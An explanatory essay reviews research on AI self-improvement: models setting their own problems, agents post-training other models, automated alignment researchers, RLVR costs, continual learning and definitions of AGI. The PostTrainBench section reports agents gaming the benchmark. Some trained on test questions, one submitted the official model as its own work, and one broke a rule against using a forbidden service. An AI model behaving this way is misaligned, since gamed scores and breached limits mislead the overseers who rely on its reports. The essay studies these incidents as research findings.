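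A model that earned rewards only for solving problems might set itself very easy ones, so Zhao and colleagues also reward it for setting useful problems. The model attempts each new problem several times, and the reward for setting it is:

- 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds
- 1 − success rate otherwise

A problem's reward is 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts, 0.5 if it solves it in four, and zero if it solves it in all or none. The reward is therefore highest for problems the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

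They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model in this way. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

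The gain in mathematics is less impressive given that the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size already scored 37.0, and much of it may come from eliciting abilities the model already had. Several models trained on selected mathematics problems also did better in mathematics. A Llama model gained 3.2 points overall from setting its own problems and 4.5 from practising on selected ones.

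The "zero" in the name refers only to the training problems. People supplied the pretrained model, the three kinds of puzzle, the prompts, the reward formula and a list of software packages that the programs could not use. They also supplied one example program, which returned its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. The model chose its own exercises within a subject that people had selected, where Python can check every answer.

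### A model that writes its own training data

In Nesov's original proposal, the model would write material and then learn from it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) comes close to this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, and sometimes chooses training settings such as the learning rate. A copy of the model trains on the material and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write material that leads to better answers.

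The score on these questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and material the model wrote itself worked better than material written by GPT-4.1. This is a good result, but it mainly shows that a model can learn to memorise a text more effectively, and remembering the facts in a linear algebra textbook is only a small part of being able to do linear algebra.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out how much of SEAL is fixed. The model fills in a template that people wrote, and a standard training procedure then produces the next version. In principle, a model could write any program that changes how its next version works.

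### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these restrictions. It gave agents a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours with one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agents received no training data or starter code, so they had to find or make the data, choose a training method, run it and submit the trained model. Pairing four base models with seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations.

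The table shows average scores, weighted so that a point counts for more on benchmarks where the base model's developer had gained little from further training. Rank and colleagues measured the scores for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the later scores come from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The benchmark's developers made cheating harder in July 2026, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable.

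| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Base models shown a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Developers' own instruction-tuned models | 51.1 |

The early gains required little skill. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, so a few examples in the prompt more than double their score. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions. The best agents have now passed that level but still score well below the official models.

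On narrow targets, agents have sometimes beaten the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google Gemma model to 89% on BFCL, a test of function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was training a general-purpose assistant, whereas the agent spent all its time on one test. The agent's score may also be inflated, because in the ten-hour runs it trained on BFCL's test questions when training three of the four base models. Another model judged every run and was supposed to lower such scores to the base model's. The 89% result presumably passed this check, but the judge can make mistakes.

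Other agents cheated in other ways. MiniMax M2.5 put ten copies of an entire test of graduate-level science questions in its training data. After several failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work. The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, 12 times in 84 runs. In one of those runs, Opus copied test problems and renamed their functions. When GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked on creative writing, it noted that it must not use OpenAI's service to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later, when the rule had probably dropped out of its context.

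The agents also seldom tried more than one approach. Nearly all used supervised fine-tuning and spent their time adjusting the data and settings. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after supervised fine-tuning.

TrainExplorer gives its agents a library of more than 300 research papers and has them change one part of the training at a time, so they can tell what helped. The agents switched to a different strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the same model in Claude Code, a standard scaffold. Their average score was 7.3 points higher. But the researchers had chosen papers in seven fields that closely match the seven benchmarks, so people had already told the agents roughly where to look.

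### Practising the skill of training models

Researchers have also made model training a skill for agents to practise. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automatic pipeline that searches research papers for datasets and turns each one into a task in which an agent trains a small model to do better on that dataset. The pipeline kept 281 tasks from 547 candidates. Among other checks, it discarded tasks on which a small base model scored almost as well as GPT-5-mini, since those would leave an agent little room for improvement.

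Stronger models attempted the tasks, and Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on records of the better attempts. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench. It completed at least one training run in all 28 combinations, up from 15.

The student was distilled from its teachers' work, so it had the same gaps. The 281 tasks included many hard mathematics problems, but the teachers' attempts at these rarely produced a better model, so the filters removed most of those attempts. The student was then relatively weak at training models for competition mathematics.

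Gao and colleagues also say they haven't yet used their agent, which trains smaller models, to train a better version of itself.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports a stronger result on a different kind of problem. The researchers asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and confident answers to questions the model can't answer. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

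Each of the agents' methods was a program that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and returned its new weights, so no agent could succeed by writing a better prompt. The agents were not allowed to use test questions, copy a stronger model's behaviour or have a larger model write the training data. Another copy of Claude checked each method's code against these rules before it ran.

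A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 60% to 90%, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore have a geometric mean of 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

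For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, so the variety of tests mattered. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method won on all seven behaviours for which the human researchers submitted ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best of so many favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this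 as a direct comparison. In a fairer test, they gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3*, an earlier Anthropic project, that an agent fine-tuned models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In another earlier project, Anthropic reported that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one.

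Claude Opus 4.8 also produced the two rejected research papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In that study, the agents had no score to improve and stuck with poor ideas. Here, they received a score after every attempt and kept improving it. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that agents can run a practice loop much better once people have built a good verifier. People did much of that work here, choosing the ten behaviours, validating the benchmarks, keeping one benchmark hidden for each behaviour and writing the rules against cheating.

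### Is there room for a billion tasks?

Nesov's 2026 estimate of a billion RLVR tasks starts from the price of computing power:

1. One gigawatt of AI computing costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost about $3 billion.
2. A large model's output costs the company that runs it about $10 per million tokens, so $3 billion buys 300 trillion tokens.
3. An attempt at a task takes about 20,000 tokens, and 16 attempts take 320,000, or roughly 300,000.
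4. 300 trillion ÷ 300,000 = 1 billion tasks.

Practice on each task would cost about $3. This estimate covers only generating the attempts, not updating the weights or running the environments, and it depends heavily on how long the attempts are.

| Tokens per attempt | Tokens per task (16 attempts) | Tasks for 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 320,000 | about 940 million |
| 200,000 | 3.2 million | about 94 million |
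| 1 million | 16 million | about 19 million |

An attempt at a long job can realistically take a million tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used nearly that many in an average PostTrainBench run, though much of that was probably text it read, which costs less than text it writes. Each run also needed up to $30 of chip time for training. At $30 per attempt and 16 attempts per task, $3 billion would pay for about 6 million such tasks, even if the tokens were free. A billion tasks is therefore plausible for short exercises but far too high for long projects.

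Making the tasks is a bigger obstacle. At $200 each, the low end of the prices Barber and Denain heard, a billion tasks would cost $200 billion, nearly 70 times as much as the computing power. Nesov accepts that this many different tasks don't exist and that people couldn't make them by hand. CodeGym has 80,000 tasks, less than 0.01% of a billion. A program could produce millions more variants, but many would teach a model the same thing, and CodeGym's results show how much poor tasks reduce the benefit.

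The tasks would also have to be at the right level of difficulty. Much of the $3 billion could go on groups of attempts that all fail, from which the model learns nothing, unless the system tracks what the model can do and adjusts the tasks as it improves. The reward in *Absolute Zero* does this for short Python puzzles, but no one has shown that it works across a billion tasks in many subjects.

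Nesov thinks a system that could make its own tasks would fill many of the gaps in what models can do. He calls this "prosaic" recursive self-improvement, because the model would get better at many tasks while its way of learning stayed the same.

### Diminishing returns to practice

Even if the tasks existed, each further increase in training might bring less improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He used published benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare doing more reinforcement learning with letting the finished model reason for longer on each question (inference scaling). He found that using 100 times as much computing power for inference typically brought the same gain as using 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

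Since 10,000 is the square of 100, matching the gain from doubling inference takes about four times as much reinforcement learning. If the ratio holds more widely, a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning would help about as much as reasoning 32 times longer. Ord thinks companies could make such increases at first only because they started with so little reinforcement learning, and that further ones will soon be impractical. Most of the later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

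The ratio comes from one company's models and a few benchmarks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the field still had no reliable way to predict the gains from reinforcement learning. They ran experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and fitted the results to S-shaped curves, on which gains are slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. A ratio measured on one part of such a curve may not hold on another.

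METR's rising time horizons suggest that models have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote. This is consistent with his argument, because newer models may also reason for longer, and he expected most of the gains to come from longer reasoning.

Ord's ratio also describes progress on a fixed set of benchmarks, whereas Nesov wants tasks in subjects that models have hardly practised. Reinforcement learning could bring poor returns in competition mathematics, where companies have already done a lot of it, and still bring high returns in a subject where it has barely begun. Those high returns would be available only in subjects for which someone can build a verifier.

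## Does general ability require learning on the job?

In the practice loops described so far, the model stops learning before it starts work, because the company releases it with its weights frozen. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems have no built-in capacity for continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel argues that general intelligence isn't near unless models soon acquire this capacity. Some of his critics think good notes or frequent retraining could work nearly as well.

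### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says he is confused by people who expect general intelligence soon and are also excited about RLVR. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies train skills into their models before release, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, this rehearsal is pointless. People don't rehearse every program they might ever need.
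3. If models won't soon learn on the job, they can't do most jobs, which depend on skills particular to one workplace.
4. So either the rehearsal is about to become pointless or general intelligence isn't near.

Patel thinks general intelligence is still a decade or two away. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought it might take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level.

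Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but he doesn't think it would be worth the trouble. The training would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need more training. A human assistant could learn each task from a few explanations and some practice.

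He makes a similar point about robots. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Companies still have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to fold laundry, because they don't have a program that learns as quickly as the human operator.

Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who compares current training with the expert systems of earlier decades. Programmers built those systems by interviewing experts and writing down their knowledge as rules. Now companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions, example answers and reasoning, and train models to imitate this material. Millidge concludes that models which need so much carefully made material still lack the core learning ability of a general intelligence. He says this moved him only slightly towards expecting a longer wait for general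 intelligence.

The comparison with expert systems fits supervised fine-tuning better than it fits reinforcement learning. An expert system could apply only the rules its programmers gave it, whereas the small model in Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting experiment found shortcuts that nobody had shown it. But people had built the exercises, so Millidge's point about how much preparation each new skill takes also applies to reinforcement learning.

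### Training once for everyone

Patel's second step is the easiest to dispute because companies might still train models in advance to use common tools, such as web browsers, even if the models could learn on the job. He concedes that teaching such a skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it.

This reply is much weaker against the third step, because no company can teach a model in advance how a particular laboratory prepares its slides or what a client meant by a recent remark. Patel thinks such details make up more of most jobs than people realize, and that the mix changes from day to day even for one person.

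Another reply is that models don't need to learn on the job if they can help researchers invent a system that does. Companies would use RLVR to produce an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies would then solve continual learning. Patel finds this very implausible because the automated researchers would lack a basic ability that children have, and he doubts that running more copies would make up for it.

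A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that the agents would only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, the commenter thinks it might take one to three years with agents that did nearly all the programming and were fairly good at interpreting experiments.

That seems right if engineering is what slows the research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were excellent at engineering, but they gave up promising ideas after small experiments and couldn't repair a badly designed study. If continual learning mostly needs better ideas, writing code faster would help less than the commenter expects.

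### Could a company of agents train itself?

The same commenter suggests looking at the whole group of agents instead of a single one. Thousands of copies of a model could work for customers and record where they fail. Other agents could study the records, decide which skill was missing, build environments to practise it, and train the next version. The group might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but with tens of thousands of copies gathering it, the group could still learn faster.

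This would weaken Patel's macrophage example, which depends on it being expensive to build a training program for every small task. If agents built the programs, the laboratory would mostly pay for computing power and the biologist's time. She might label a few hundred dots, and the agents could train a small add-on to the model for her slides. This would still be a clumsy way to learn a hundred such things a day, and somebody would have to supply the correct answers each time.

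*ImportAI 449*, commenting on the PostTrainBench results, predicts that within two years models will be able to take an objective, find an openly available model and improve it for that purpose without help. The agents in the previous section already do a fair amount of this, but people gave them a benchmark to improve on. The predicted models would have to identify what they needed to learn and build a trustworthy test for it.

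Some skills would stay out of reach. The commenter's example is winning a war, which a model couldn't practice repeatedly because nobody can send 1,000 copies of it into 1,000 different wars. Patel sees the same problem in court cases and election campaigns.

Patel describes a version of the idea that he heard from Millidge, in which specialised agents work and bring what they learn back to a central model. He expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants would learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might learn almost nothing new.

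### Notes as a substitute

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models can learn on the job without any change to their weights. After each task, the model would write brief memories, such as "this company prefers German", and a longer record of what it did and learned. The memories would stay in its context, the text it can read at any moment, while the longer records would stay on disk until the model needed them. AI products already do this, though not very well. According to the essay, this is because good notes are hard to write, since a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know and how that copy will react to the note.

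Models could practise writing and using notes. In the essay's proposed method, a model finishes a task and writes its notes, and fresh copies then attempt other tasks with those notes available. Most of these tasks would be similar to the original, but about a tenth would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore a note. The reward would be the copies' combined performance minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. The author hadn't tested the idea.

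The space would fill up, but perhaps slowly. In the essay's example, a model has room for a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half lasts 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it lasts 500 days. By then the company would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them. If new versions came out every day instead of every few months, this process would be hard to distinguish from continual learning.

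The essay distinguishes giving a model the right information from making it more intelligent, which it leaves to new versions of the model. Supplying information between versions is enough for an agent that answers a company's phones. It is enough for the biologist only if she can put what she knows about her slides into words and examples that the model can use.

Patel's critics add that practice might improve this kind of learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning on varied tasks could do for agency what pretraining did for common sense, producing agents that take notes and work out an unfamiliar job as they do it. One of Patel's readers proposed a good test of this idea, which is to check whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster after release, with no further training. If they do, the rehearsal that Patel considers pointless would be improving models'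 ability to learn.

### Byrnes's argument against imitation

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, argued that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating a system that has it, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself several board games. A rule changes AlphaZero's weights after it plays, and it gets better the longer it runs. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way. Adults have built new ways of thinking since they were 15, as well as gaining knowledge, and he doubts that any set of notes could give a 15-year-old the equivalent of 20 years in a profession.

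Byrnes imagines a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout, starting with random moves and improving over a million rounds of training. A network like a language model learns from the whole history to predict each next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by continuing the record. Byrnes asks whether it will keep improving for another ten million moves, as the original program might, and discover strategies that weren't in the record.

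Byrnes thinks it won't. The original program improved because its weights changed millions of times, each change building on earlier ones. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its network's temporary activity while choosing a move. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the learning program and run it, but a real network can represent only a much narrower range of programs. Byrnes argues that, in practice, finding out what a learning program will know after millions of steps requires running it for millions of steps, which is no longer imitation.

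He accepts that a model can imitate a little learning. Research from 2022 suggests that learning from a prompt can resemble a few steps of real weight updates. He thinks a model could also imitate a person who has just spent a month on a new branch of mathematics, if the training data contained such people. He doubts that it could imitate the month of learning itself well enough to learn a subject that the data didn't contain.

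Byrnes warned against concluding from this that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence. The argument also does not rule out systems that keep changing a model's weights after release. It therefore does not count against Nesov's original proposal, because a model that studied linear algebra by doing exercises would then train on them.

In the discussion that followed, however, Byrnes went further and said that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either. He also doubted that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, though he said this was separate from the argument about imitation.

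### Can a model understand what it wrote down?

The main objection was that a model can spread its learning over many tokens by writing a conclusion down, reading it back and building on it. After a bug, for example, it could leave itself a note about where to look next time.

Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve difficult problems that went beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. Each token passes through the model's layers in order, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build up the whole chain of ideas from nothing. The weights don't change between tokens, so the model has to make sense of the books again at each one.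 He thinks the model's own notes don't help, because it has to make sense of them in the same way.

A human student can also find the first page baffling. But she changes as she studies, and after a few weeks she can understand the same sentence at a glance.

The critic answered that some explanations are much easier to absorb than others, and that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit it well, notice when one has failed, and try another. He agreed that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. He also argued that a model might automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because there is still so much to do with existing concepts.

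Another commenter said Byrnes's reasoning could once have been used to argue that models couldn't do the eight-hour programming tasks they do today, since an agent has to learn its way around an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes doesn't count that as learning. He said somebody who had read billions of lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew.

Others pointed to experiments in which a frozen network, trained on records of another program's training, seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes objected that the network might only have copied the other program's best strategies. A player who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent, then wins on the second try, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. He asked for a case in which the network kept improving beyond the best play it had seen. The commenter who had offered one such result agreed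 that he had misread its graph, though he still thought another part of the study might show real learning.

Nobody in the discussion could point to a test of the linear algebra prediction. A test would require pretraining a large model on data that excludes a whole field and everything that depends on it. Until someone runs one, Byrnes's argument is a good reason to doubt that longer contexts alone will produce new sciences, but the claim about what notes can never do rests on intuition about how many steps understanding takes.

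It also bears less on Patel's biologist than it seems. A model has already learned what a macrophage is, how cells look under a microscope and why preparation affects a slide. It still needs to learn how these ideas apply in one laboratory. A model could do that well and still fail to learn linear algebra from a book, so Patel's third step might be wrong even if Byrnes is right.

### Nesov's ranking

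Nesov makes a related distinction between pretraining, which gives a model some competence in nearly everything, and RLVR, which gives it much deeper and more creative skill, but only in the areas it practises. He cites models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, as evidence of how much practice can improve a narrow skill.

He ranks in-context learning below both. It needs far fewer examples than pretraining, but he thinks models grasp new concepts less well this way. One reason is that models mostly learn how to use their context during pretraining, which rewards predicting the next token, not becoming an expert over a long session. He says, for example, that no model could reach the level of the best human chess players just by learning within its context.

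A commenter objected that chess takes an unusual amount of computation to learn, so it may exaggerate the gap. Nesov's ranking also compares different methods on different skills, and he gives no experiment that uses all three methods to teach the same skill. But the ranking fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which repeated criticism didn't teach agents how to redesign a bad experiment.

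In principle, a model could store much more than notes. Nesov imagines each user having a large memory alongside the shared model, with the system updating that memory as it reads. He calculates the cost using a current AI chip, which rents for about $3.40 an hour and can read 8 terabytes of memory per second. Ten dollars buys roughly 10,600 seconds of chip time, so at $10 per million tokens, the chip could read about 85 gigabytes for each token, as much as a smaller language model occupies. Such a memory could hold deep skills, but nobody has a method for training the updates to work as well as RLVR does.

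Nesov therefore expects the first products sold as continual learning to offer little more than very long contexts, though they could still be valuable and take over a lot of work. He thinks AI companies would get closer to general intelligence by automating the creation of RLVR tasks, which they could do while training each new model, than by adding learning on the job that is only as good as in-context learning.

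### Thirty hours on an island

The best recent experiment on learning from notes is reported in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents read text descriptions of their surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. They had no assigned task, but a starting file described them as curious and easily bored.

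Every hour, the software cleared each agent's context and reset the island. The weights never changed, and only the agent's own files carried over, including a diary of events, a file of general knowledge and any programs it had written.

The agents built towers, spelled names with cubes, invented a kind of basketball and ran experiments. One found that throwing the rock hard produced new cubes. Seven recorded that jumping before a throw sends a block much higher. Twelve wrote down a way to combine jumps with movement to reach high ground. The only agent that did not write this down never got onto a raised platform.

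Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents four tasks and compared them with fresh copies that had never seen the island. The experienced agents generally did better. One task was to put as many objects as possible on top of the highest rock. The experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects, while 13 fresh copies averaged 3.5, according to the Polish technology site CHIP.pl.

Cloos and colleagues then edited the agents' notes to find out what had made the difference. Deleting the entries on a technique made an agent worse at the task that needed it, so the notes had helped the agents, rather than just recording claims that they had improved.

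The files also preserved mistakes. The agents rarely deleted anything, so an error could mislead every later session. One agent recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed, then discovered by accident hours later that it could. Removing a false belief that an agent had picked up during its 30 hours improved its performance.

This is good evidence that a frozen model can learn a new place without instruction. It is closer to Patel's case than to Byrnes's, because jumping and throwing were familiar ideas and the agents only had to find out how they worked on this island. The tests took place on the same island, so they don't show that the agents had become better at learning in other places. The agent the paper describes most fully made few new discoveries in its last 15 hours, which it spent mainly laying out patterns and constellations. AlphaZero, by contrast, kept getting stronger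 as it played.

### Other results from notes and memory

Notes can help other agents too. In *AgentGarten* (2026), agents played games in simulated worlds, wrote playbooks about what they had learned and passed them to agents starting afresh. In one game, a pair of agents had to herd four sheep into a pen. The first pair had penned three when time ran out, but every later pair penned all four. The score couldn't rise any further, so we can't learn much from this game about how long such improvement can last.

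*OpenKAGE* (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared library of skills in a survival game. Each agent chose its own goals. By day 30 of the game, an agent could use about 132 skills, only 44 of which it had written itself. Between 62% and 65% of the skills that agents used had come from another agent. With the main model tested, 94% of those borrowed skills ran without an error, though a skill could run without achieving what the agent wanted. This supports the idea that a group can learn faster than its members would alone, at least when they share the same world.

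Researchers have also started to train memory directly, much as *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains an agent to explore software and remember what it has already tried. The agent earns rewards for reaching something new, such as code in the program that hasn't run before, so nobody has to label its memories as good or bad. It explored better than openly available models and about as deeply as one closed model, while using fewer tokens. The reward works because a computer can check whether code has run, and it would be harder to define for a memory about what a client likes.

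### Changing the weights after release

Longer contexts leave room for more notes. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026) reports that several companies offer contexts of one to two million tokens, and that two million tokens is about 25 novels. But the model still has to find the right passage and understand it each time. Putting knowledge into the weights would avoid this, but could cause the forgetting described earlier.

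One common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A company can keep a separate set of these for each customer. An article in *Transformer* compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing a recipe but would never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. In February 2026, Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and produces the extra weights immediately, without the usual training. With this method, as with the self-written study material in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, remembering a document is much easier than mastering its subject.

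Google has tried changing the network's design. Its Titans system adds a small memory module that updates its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Its later Nested Learning method combines layers that change quickly with others that change slowly, so that new material is less likely to overwrite old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard networks on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could pick up new skills in real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

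Some companies already retrain models on real use. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has updated its Composer model by reinforcement learning on its users' sessions as often as every five hours. This is the closest practical example of the collective learning that Patel's critic described, though the updates improve one shared model and don't teach it the habits of a particular office. Programming also gives unusually clear signs of success, while it's much less obvious which actions a model should repeat after a day of meetings and emails.

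Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would have to gather training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was facing, and add new knowledge without losing the old. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The published results are more modest. Notes work well in small simulated worlds, and weight updates work for facts, small adjustments and programming. The results don't yet show a model learning an unfamiliar job over several months, which would be needed to refute Patel's third step.

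## Would a system assembled from trained skills be a general intelligence?

Suppose AI companies keep adding trained skills until one model does nearly all office work well. Some people would call that model a general intelligence, and others would call it a huge collection of narrow skills. They disagree mainly about what general intelligence requires. If broad performance is enough, the model might qualify regardless of how it acquired its skills. If it must also learn new skills about as easily as a person does, having many trained skills is little evidence that it qualifies. Unfamiliar games are a fairly simple test of this ability, and language models long did badly at them. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on most levels of one such benchmark.

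### Four standards

According to *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the early 2000s because they wanted researchers to move beyond "narrow AI". People now use at least four standards for what counts as AGI.

Some researchers judge general intelligence by breadth of performance. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that Morris's team put the language models of the time one level lower, at "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a harsher assessment, saying the team credited those models only with competent narrow skills.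 In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different standard, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI similarly, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

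OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, count economic definitions among several recent attempts to weaken the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones.

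The fourth standard is human-like flexibility, judged by behaviour. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by conversation and problem-solving, without examining what happens inside them. Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say the best models already meet the first two tiers and conclude that AGI is here.

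### An office system that needs three months per task

A system might do 5,000 office tasks, from bookkeeping to drafting contracts, each as well as a good professional. If a customer wanted a different task done, the developer would have to build exercises and train the system for three months before it could do that task well too.

This system comes close to being a general intelligence if the standard is breadth, since no human could do all 5,000 tasks. But Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system should be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their marks for storing new memories, so a system that got full marks on everything else and none for that would score 90%.

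The assembled system does far worse on learning efficiency. A new employee might learn an office task in two weeks, or about 80 hours. Suppose the developer writes 10,000 exercises, the system attempts each one 16 times, and each attempt covers half an hour of human work. The system then gets the equivalent of 80,000 hours of practice, 1,000 times as much as the employee.

Whether a system assembled from trained skills meets the economic standard depends on how often the work changes. If a job brings one new task a month, about three tasks will be in training at any time, and an employer can probably cope. If it brings one every working day, which is closer to Patel's picture of most jobs, about 65 tasks will be in training. Each round of training also costs money. A million-dollar programme makes sense for a task that 10,000 firms share, but not for one laboratory's method of preparing slides.

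Whether such a system would seem generally intelligent from its behaviour depends on what a judge asks it to do. A judge who tested skills close to the ones it was trained on would be very impressed, but one who asked for a new skill would have to wait three months while the system was trained. Chen and colleagues say slow learning doesn't matter, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good at chess as one who needed a single year. That seems right about chess but much less convincing about general intelligence, since the two masters might differ a great deal in how quickly they could learn bridge.

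### Faster training, or no developer

Now suppose that the training takes an hour. The developer could achieve this by using about 2,200 times as many chips, but the system would still need 80,000 hours' worth of practice, so by Chollet's standard it would be no more intelligent. If the developer instead found a way to teach the same task with ten exercises, the system would have become a better learner. The customer would be delighted in either case and would notice no difference between the two systems.

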